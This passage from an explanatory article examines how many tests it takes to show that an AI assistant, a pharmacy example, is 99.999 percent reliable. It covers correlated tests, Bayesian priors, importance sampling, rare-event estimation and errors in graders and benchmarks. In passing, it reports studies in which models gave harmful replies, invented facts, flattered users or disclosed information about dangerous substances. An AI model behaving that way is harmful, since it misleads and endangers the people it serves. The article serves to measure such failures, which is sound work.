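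| ρ | Design effect | Independent tests that 300,000 runs are worth | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 151,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 27,500 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The design effect is an approximation, but for ρ = 0.5 a direct calculation gives the same answer. The correlation is 0.5 if the assistant fails half the time on a few queries and never on the rest. A hundred runs would almost certainly expose any such faulty query, so a test with no failures means that none of the 3,000 queries was faulty. By the rule of three, faulty queries could still make up one in 1,000 of those that patients will send. The assistant would fail on half of these, for an overall rate of one failure in 2,000.

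A tester who has seen no failures can't work out ρ from the results and has to assume a value. For language models, a high value is safer. Besides the juggling problem, Kim and colleagues describe two others, each tested on a different model, in which a single input value accounted for most of the failures, 81 percent in one and 86 percent in the other. In one of these, a problem about sweetened coffee, a small mathematics model tended to convert cups into teaspoons without being asked when the recipe called for one cup of water. Even 100,000 versions of that problem would miss most of the failures if none of them used one cup of water.

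Running the same prompts on several models causes a similar problem. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) reports 604 successes in 604 runs, which came from running the same 151 prompts on four models.

### What a clean record says about the future

Butler and Finelli thought that statistical testing could never establish the reliability of the software that flies an aircraft. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Even if 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so to meet the target it can fail on only about three inputs in a million billion. A target of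 99.999 percent accuracy per query allows a failure rate 3.6 billion times higher.

Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception that fits the pharmacy assistant. If inputs arrive slowly in real use but a tester can run them quickly, even the aviation target can be practical to test. With one input a day in real use and a tenth of a second per test, the testing would take 1.3 years. The chain needs 300 days to receive 300,000 queries, but a hundred copies of the assistant, taking ten seconds per query, could answer them in about eight hours. Butler and Finelli caution that somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

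Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program will keep working after a long run without failure. They started from complete ignorance, treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For *t* = *t*₀ this is one half. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of doing so for another 10,000.

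By the same formula, after 300,000 correct answers in a row, the assistant has a 45 percent chance of answering the next year's 365,000 queries without a mistake. This is consistent with 95 percent confidence in 99.999 percent accuracy, because at that accuracy three or four mistakes a year are normal. If the chain wanted a 95 percent chance of a year with no mistakes, the assistant would first need to answer 19 years' worth of queries, or nearly seven million, without a mistake.

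Finding and repairing faults during testing gets slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini followed one command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. The average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failure. This is a problem for language models, because a developer can't correct one faulty line and leave the rest unchanged. If the chain rewrites the assistant's instructions after a mistake at query 250,000, or the provider replaces the model, the earlier answers came from a different system. Those answers are still some evidence about the new system, but they can't simply be counted towards the 300,000.

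Building the assistant from several programs that vote doesn't avoid the test either. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together only about once in 33 million hours. But if joint failures actually occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably still show none, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the time between joint failures more than 300-fold. To learn how often the programs fail together, the engineer has to test them together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

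British nuclear guidelines at the time never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which is ten times the failure rate that 99.999 percent reliability allows. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit of this kind, though readers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. They added that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and the marking were right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

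### What earlier evidence can save

The chain usually knows something about the assistant's failure rate before the test. It may have tested last year's version, and it seems wasteful to ignore those results. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence. Before the test, the tester states how probable she considers each failure rate (the prior). She then updates those probabilities with the results.

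Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two numbers, *a* and *b*. After *x* failures in *n* tests, *a* becomes *a* + *x* and *b* becomes *b* + *n*, so the expected failure rate moves from *a*/*b* to (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *n*). The tester's prior knowledge counts for roughly as much as *b* earlier tests. A tester with no prior knowledge uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The table applies this method to the assistant.

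| Earlier evidence | Probability, before the new test, that the target is met | Further clean tests needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | practically 0% | 300,000 |
| 200,000 clean queries on last year's version, at full value | 86% | 100,000 |
| The same, at half value | 63% | 200,000 |
| 200,000 queries on last year's version with two failures, at full value | 32% | 430,000 |

Good earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed by two-thirds, while bad earlier evidence increases it. The size of the effect depends on how relevant last year's version is to this year's, which the test itself can't measure. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. If a new language model runs behind the same pharmacy screen, one reasonable person could count the earlier evidence in full and another could disregard it.

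A small test may contribute very little when the claim is ambitious. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million. They work through two sets of prior beliefs that allow this conclusion. Under the first, the program already has a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, and under the second, the chance is almost exactly 50 percent. In both cases, the engineer learns almost nothing from the test.

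A developer's good record doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If a company's last ten systems all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh will is 11/12, or 92 percent. This estimate assumes that somebody verified the first ten, which would have taken about three million tests if their targets were 99.999 percent.

Writing the prior down lets other people challenge it. Strigini (2025) argues that stating such an argument formally may show that a claim is outlandish but that a similar one can be proved, usually because the similar claim is more modest and someone has found the missing evidence. The chain might find that it can defend 99.99 percent, which takes 30,000 tests without an error.

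### The cost of 300,000 tests

Suppose a model's answer to a short prescription question costs one cent to produce and takes a pharmacist a minute to check. For a professional task that takes a person an hour, suppose the model's attempt costs a dollar and takes an expert 15 minutes to check, which is roughly the ratio of checking to working time in OpenAI's GDPval test. Suppose also that the pharmacist and the expert both earn GDPval's median wage of about $54 an hour. The model prices are only illustrative, but they hardly affect the total because checking costs so much more.

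| Purpose | Tests | Short question, running | Short question, checking | Hour-long task, running | Hour-long task, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the bound, no failures allowed | 300,000 | $3,000 | $270,000 | $300,000 | $4 million |
| Prove it with up to 12 failures | 2 million | $20,000 | $1.8 million | $2 million | $27 million |
| Measure the rate to within a tenth | 10 million | $100,000 | $9 million | $10 million | $135 million |

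A large pharmacy chain could afford the 300,000 tests in the first row if the questions were short, and its records may already contain that many real questions. Most of the expense disappears if a program can check the answers, as it can for a dose calculated from a patient's weight.

When each task takes an hour, collecting enough tasks may be harder than funding the test. GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks, would need 227 times as many. If experts also had to do each task to produce an answer key, their work would take 300,000 hours, or 150 people working for a year, and cost another $16 million.

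The checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject one correct answer in 1,000, a perfect assistant will appear to fail 300 times in 300,000 queries. Rechecking those 300 answers takes only a few hours. Wrong answers that a checker accepts are harder to deal with, because nobody looks at them again.

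## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

A tester who has some idea which queries cause failures can estimate a rare failure rate without millions of random tests. She tests those queries more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this when she calculates the rate. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Suppose 1 percent of the pharmacy's queries ask about a child's dose. The assistant gets one in 1,000 of these wrong and never fails on anything else, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. The tester would expect only one failure in 100,000 random queries. Instead of sampling at random, she makes children's doses half of her test and weights each query by its type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test.

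| | Children's doses | All other queries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real queries | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each query | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Queries tested | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures expected | 50 | 0 |

She estimates the failure rate by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of tests. The result is 50 × 0.02 / 100,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. The estimate uses about 50 failures, and random testing would need five million queries to produce that many.

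Such an estimate is right on average as long as every query the assistant can fail on has some chance of appearing in the test, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant also fails on one in 100,000 of the other queries, which doubles its true failure rate. It will then have a 61 percent chance of passing all 50,000 of the other queries in the test, which would make the estimate about half the true rate. If it fails on one of them, that failure will count 99 times as much as a failure on a child's dose, and the estimate will be about 50 percent too high.

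### Learning where the failures are

This tester already suspected that children's doses were a problem. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which finds the suspect inputs by itself. They tried it on nine school arithmetic problems with blanks for names, objects and numbers. In one, several fish called remoras attach themselves to a dolphin, and the model has to work out their combined length as a percentage of the dolphin's. Filling in the blanks gives roughly 100,000 variants of each problem. A formula supplies the right answer to every variant, so marking takes almost no work.

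The model answers each variant several times, and its most common answer counts. Ties count as failures. Voting removes many scattered errors but not those a model makes repeatedly. In one remora variant, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, had to divide 319 by 1,276, which is exactly 25 percent. Only three of its eight attempts gave that answer, but the others were split among values such as 24.75 and 24.7, so a vote would pick the right answer.

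The cross-entropy method then works as follows.

1. At the start, every value for every blank is equally likely.
2. The program draws a batch of variants, runs the model on them and keeps the failures.
3. For each blank, it calculates how often each value occurs among the failures, using the weights to correct for any oversampling. It moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
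4. It repeats the second and third steps, for ten rounds in all.
5. It mixes in between 10 and 50 percent of variants drawn evenly from the whole list, so that any variant can still appear.

The failure rate then comes from the same weighted sum as in the pharmacy example.

The fraction 2/7 occurs in most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the juggling problem. It is one of 31 fractions, so the probability of drawing it starts at about 3 percent. If 2/7 makes up 82 percent of the failures in every batch, that probability rises to 11 percent after one round and 54 percent after ten.

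A value like this shows where to test but does not fully explain the failures. The published failure rates imply that gpt-oss-20b still solved about 99 percent of the variants containing 2/7. It had trouble with particular products, such as 84 × 2/7, for which it gave 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, had a similar problem with fruit fields, where a field size of 35 accounted for 81 percent of its failures. With larger votes, the failures became even more concentrated, until practically all of them came from 35 × 43, a multiplication that appears in only one variant in 540.

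### How many tests it saves

Kim and colleagues compared how many tests random sampling and their method need for an equally precise estimate, including the tests used for learning. A saving of 16 in the table means random sampling needs 16 times as many tests. The smallest vote had 4 answers and the largest had 16 for Gemini and Qwen, while gpt-oss-20b's had 8 and 24.

| Problem | Model | Failure rate, largest vote | Saving, smallest vote | Saving, largest vote |
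|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit field | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.095% | 1.1 | 156 |
| Remoras | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.061% | 3.7 | 16 |
| Juggling | gpt-oss-20b | 0.034% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Popcorn | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.6% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Across all the problems and settings, savings ranged from a factor of 0.95, slightly worse than random sampling, to 156. Most were above 2, and the 156 is exceptional. The method helps least when failures are scattered, as they are on the popcorn problem, and Kim and colleagues expect it to help less without voting. They also count a vote of 16 answers as one test, so the number of model runs is 16 times the number of tests. The comparison is still fair because random sampling uses the same votes.

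The savings also come from the best combinations of batch size and test size. Kim and colleagues could pick these because they had already run the models on every variant and knew how accurate each estimate was. A tester with a new problem would have to guess which combination to use. Kim and colleagues say that the share of evenly drawn variants in the last step needs little tuning, which is true for most problems. But in the case with the largest saving, raising that share from 10 to 30 percent reduced the saving from 156 to 85.

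Failure rates this precise make it possible to compare models that all look nearly perfect. On the remora problem, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate with votes of 16, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The ranking of the models changes from one problem to the next.

| Problem | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
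| Remoras | 0.025% | 0.033% | 0.061% |
| Juggling | 0.052% | none found | 0.11% |
| Eggs on trays | 0.16% | none found | none found |
| Rolling a die | 2.6% | 0.34% | 7.2% |

gpt-oss-20b did best on remoras and worst on eggs. A buyer who saw only the first row would choose the wrong model for counting eggs, and the two tasks are much more alike than a refill request and a question about three interacting drugs.

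### How close this comes to five nines

The lowest nonzero failure rate that Kim and colleagues measured is 0.017 percent, for gpt-oss-20b on the remora problem with votes of 24. That is about a sixth of the failure rate that three nines allows, but 17 times the rate that five nines allows.

Where a model never failed, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of about one failure in 190,000, which would satisfy five nines. But this bound treats a million simulated votes as separate trials. Generating fresh answers for every vote would have taken too much computation, so they stored between 16 and 40 answers to each variant and drew the votes from this pool, often reusing answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the pool holds about 1.6 million answers, while a million votes with 16 fresh answers each would require 16 million. If each of the 100,000 variants counts as one trial, the bound is ten times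 weaker, about one in 19,000. Resampling affects the measured savings less, because both ways of sampling drew on the same pool.

A more basic difficulty is that the cross-entropy method needs failures to update its sampling probabilities. A model that fails once in 100,000 has a 1 percent chance of failing at all in a batch of 1,000. In a batch of 100,000, the largest that Kim and colleagues used, a tester would expect one failure, and she could not tell from it alone whether the fraction, the number of balls or the juggler's name had caused it.

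The method can also miss a pattern across two blanks, because it adjusts each blank separately. If a model failed only when both fractions in the juggling problem were the same, every fraction would occur equally often among the failures, so the program would learn nothing from them.

### Outputs as rare as one in a billion

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by random testing. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens, such as scraps of Python code or English words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as most likely to come next. For each model and kind of text, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first at rates between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They found the true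 rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method 65,536 model runs.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. A program finds which input tokens push the model towards the rare output and draws those tokens more often. The other two methods record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally before it ranks the tokens. They then estimate how often the activations would reach the extreme values that the rare output requires, without looking for an input that produces it.

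The better of these two methods splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. In the same way, a pharmacy could record the number of customers and the number of staff off sick on each of 1,000 days, then pair every customer count with every sickness count to get a million artificial days. These days are realistic only if the two numbers are independent, which they would not be in a flu epidemic.

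Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach, because importance sampling relies on a search that can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function from cryptography. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy, since the function's outputs behave like random numbers.

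Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that even with small models, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted all their estimates with a correction fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know for a real failure.

Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. A probability of one in 100,000, for example, is the product of five probabilities of one in ten. The program starts with ordinary activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the rare output, generates new ones that are at least as close, and repeats this until some of them produce it. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability. The method was less biased than pairing on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as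 good on the two-layer model. Pairing tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, but Parulekar and Liu point out that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

Staged sampling can also work with only prompts and replies, without access to a model's activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often a prompt sets off an extremely long reply in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates took only 200 runs. But a program built the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that the results do not show how often such replies would occur in real use.

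Reply length suits this method because a program can measure how close it is getting to a failure. There may be no such measure for wrong prescriptions, since an assistant that confuses two drugs with similar names may answer every closely related query correctly.

### Rare answers to the same query

The methods so far look for rare inputs, but a model can also give a rare bad answer to an ordinary-looking input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled tokens at random, with 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them.

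Angell and colleagues estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples by drawing replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used the method to estimate how often two models invented facts or flattered the user, though only on 20 leading questions for each fault.

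The pharmacy chain could not use this method on a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internal parameters. The method also relies on a second model to judge the replies, and that model makes mistakes. A more important finding for the chain is that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If wrong answers about prescriptions depend on wording in the same way, a precise failure rate for one phrasing will be a poor guide to the rate for another patient's phrasing.

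A newer method, described by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, samples only from the original model and needs no altered one. It uses the model's internal activations to pick out half-written replies that look likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts sampling effort towards them.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

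A chain that has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how bad the worst of the next million will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) answer this kind of question by extending the trend among the worst queries already tested. For each query, they find the probability *p* that a single run produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of queries.

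In the invented example below, the tester has results for up to 1,000 queries and forecasts the results for larger numbers. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln *p* by 5/6 in this example.

| Number of queries | Probability of failure on the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
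| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 780 | Forecast |

These probabilities are for the worst query, and the average failure rate would be much lower. This kind of forecast is therefore most useful for errors that must not happen even once.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent over a wider range of sample sizes. The failure rates at 99.99 and 99.999 percent accuracy also differ by a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

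In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran each query at least 100 times and counted all replies containing a keyword that indicated the information was given. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Their forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample and assumed that later queries would come from the same mix as the tested ones.

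*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds that the usual forecasts of rare failures tend to be too high, which is the safer error, but become too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test sample. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures follow the trend more closely. But a model's results on common inputs can't be used to predict its results on rare ones if the two are only weakly related.

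### Failures that the test can't reach

Importance sampling can miss failures for a similar reason. An input that never appears in the test adds nothing to the estimate, however often it fails in real use. Inputs that appear too rarely can be almost as harmful, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. The few failures found among them get enormous weights, so the estimate varies widely from one test to the next or collapses.

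Under-coverage can occur even when the tester sees plenty of failures. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that mixes a model with a misbehaving version of it and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter imagines a misbehaving version that always insults people by calling them "numbskull", while the original would say "buffoon". Mixing in more of the misbehaving version would produce more insults but would not make "buffoon" more common, so the tester's estimate would cover the wrong insult.

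Kim and colleagues could list every variant of their problems, but nobody can list everything a patient might type. Suppose the pharmacy's tester draws 90,000 queries from the kinds she suspects and 10,000 at random from the chain's records. She can measure the failure rate on the suspect kinds very precisely, but she has only the 10,000 random queries for estimating the rate of failures she did not suspect. If none of those queries fails in an unexpected way, she can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit of about one such failure in 3,300 queries. To show that unsuspected failures occur less than once in 100,000 queries, she still needs about 300,000 random ones.

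## Marking and sampling open-ended work

Somebody has to mark those 300,000 answers, and no marker is perfect. If one mark in 100 is wrong, the wrong marks outnumber the failures of a 99.999 percent accurate system by a thousand to one. Nobody could then distinguish that system from one that never fails or one that fails ten times as often.

### Errors in the answer key

Many tests of language models come with an answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked questions from 15 well-known tests, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which leading models scored about 95 percent. Developers had begun to drop such tests because they assumed that the models' remaining errors came mostly from faulty questions.

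Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed ambiguous or self-contradictory questions. In one question, the number of cow stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. In another, somebody has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the key gives 2. The researchers call a test cleaned this way a "platinum" benchmark, because a perfect score is possible.

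| Test | Questions checked | Faulty questions or keys | Average errors per model, before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

The developers' assumption was about half right for GSM8K and almost entirely wrong for Winograd, where nearly all the errors were the models' own. (Vendrow and colleagues give a fault rate of 5 percent for GSM8K in their introduction, but 27 in 300 is 9 percent.)

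All 24 models still failed some of the cleaned questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus, got exactly 737 and rounded up to 738 buses. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but errors in an answer key can distort any model's score.

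Even the cleaned tests are too small and too rough to measure 99.999 percent accuracy. Together they have 3,000 questions, so by the rule of three a perfect score on all of them would only show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The cleaning also missed any ambiguous question that every model read as its author did. Another team had human experts recheck 100 of the same questions, and the two teams agreed on 99. On the remaining question, an expert on the other team had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One error in 100 is good for rechecking a test, but it is 1,000 times the failure rate that 99.999 percent accuracy allows.

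### Audits of coding tests

Computer code seems easier to mark because a program can run it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, a model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies a set of hidden tests. Three engineers checked each task before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked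 for features that the description had not asked for.

OpenAI considers the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable person. A perfect programmer would therefore score about 84 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the best model at the time.

Other faults push scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them it recalled the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory.

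OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers reviewed the same 286, five to a task, and judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let wrong fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter did not pick out, so more tasks may be broken.

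The best models pass 80.3 percent of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. This is narrower than OpenAI's category of broken tasks, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

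### What a grader's mistakes do to a rare failure rate

Most professional work has no answer key and can't be checked by a program, so a person or another model has to grade it. Suppose a grader catches 95 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good ones. The table shows the results when it marks a million answers.

| True failure rate | Wrong answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are really wrong |
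|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The same grader that works well for a system that is 99 percent accurate is almost useless for measuring one that is 99.999 percent accurate. Fewer than one in 100 of the answers it flags in the more accurate system are real failures, so it flags about a hundred times as many answers as actually fail.

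In principle, a tester can correct for this. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and *f* is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then a system with failure rate *p* will have a share *q* = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of its answers flagged. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

But the tester has to know *f* very precisely. If she believes it is 0.1 percent and it is really 0.101 percent, a perfect system will appear to fail once in 95,000 answers. To measure *f* to within one in 100,000, she would need about ten million answers that she already knew to be good.

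It is much easier to have an expert recheck everything the grader flags, which takes about 50 hours for 300,000 answers, at ten minutes per flag. Missed failures are also manageable if the grader misses them at random, because testing 316,000 answers instead of 300,000 makes up for missing 5 percent of them. But a grader that shares a weakness with the assistant will miss the same kind of failure every time, and testing more answers won't help.

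### Model graders and human experts

Using one language model to mark another's work is cheap, and researchers do it routinely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared such a grader with the examiners of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Three models took the chamber's 2025 qualifying examination, in which candidates write a judgment. The official committee marked their answers out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

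| Author of the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 points for the use of legal provisions, while the committee gave each zero. Their scores were close only for language and style. Karp and colleagues report that the committee also thought the judgments were legally sound at first, and found the faults on closer reading. Three texts are a very small sample, GPT-4o was already an old model, and the committee probably knew that it was marking a machine's work. Still, none of these limitations easily explains a gap of 77 points on one text.

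A newer grader does much better. For *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 45 solutions to German law cases, a third each from people working alone, people using AI, and models. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing its source, and GPT-5.4-mini marked it by the same criteria. The model's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale, but its mark for a single solution was typically 10.8 points too high or too low. These errors cancel out in an average but not in a count of rare failures, because a harsh mark for a harmless answer doesn't offset a generous mark for a dangerous one.

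The model and the reviewers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution should pass. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. *LexRubric* (2026), another legal test, reports a similar kappa of 0.589 between a model and three legal experts, with agreement on 79 percent of the individual points in the marking scheme. The grader in the table above makes far fewer mistakes than the models in these tests.

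GPT-5.4-mini's scores also correlated less with the reviewers' scores on solutions written by models (0.64) than on those written by people (0.76). In a statistical test of whether it could replace a reviewer, it matched or beat three of the five reviewers on people's work and none of them on models' work. Five reviewers are too few to settle the matter, but all six grader models that Nagl and colleagues tried had the same weakness. This matters because the pharmacy chain would need them to mark models' work.

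Having several models vote on each mark helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that model graders agree with one another more than they agree with people. When five of them judged the quality of answers to questions about culture, their agreement with people was 88 percent as high as people's agreement with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, it was only 58 and 66 percent as high. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer marking criteria increased agreement among the model graders but not their agreement with people. A unanimous vote may therefore reflect a mistake that the models share.

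### When experts disagree

No grader can agree with all the experts if the experts disagree with each other. In Nagl and colleagues' study, three reviewers marked each solution, and their highest and lowest marks were 23.9 points apart on average. They also cite a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for each exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and 4 points are enough to pass.

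In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers. All 29 agreed well where the rules specified how to mark. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgment, the three examiners split between two sensible readings, and the models overwhelmingly followed the majority. A developer who chooses the grader that best matches a panel of experts will likewise adopt the majority's reading, without anyone deciding that it is right.

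Some disagreement between markers goes away when the case includes more information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines physicians' marks for AI answers in a test of medical conversations. Disagreement depended mostly on the individual case and very little on which physicians were marking. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked information that somebody could have supplied, while true medical ambiguity made no difference. The pharmacy chain could therefore reduce disputes by including the patient's kidney function in every test query, but this would not remove them, because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

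If two competent pharmacists disagree about whether to accept one answer in 50, a 99.999 percent standard can't define a failure as "an answer that a pharmacist would reject". One of the two would reject at least one answer in 100, however good the assistant was.

### What counts as a failure

A patient's question can have many good answers, so the chain needs a narrower definition of failure than any departure from a model answer. It can count only answers that could injure somebody. Or it can write down requirements, such as never exceeding the maximum dose and always referring a patient whose blood test is overdue, and count any breach. Under either definition, a clumsy explanation would lower the quality of the service but not raise its failure rate.

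*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures in a similar way. It describes Paimon, a system of AI agents that sets up and runs simulations of how atoms move. An error is benign if the result remains valid, loud if the simulation crashes or gives an absurd result, and silent otherwise.

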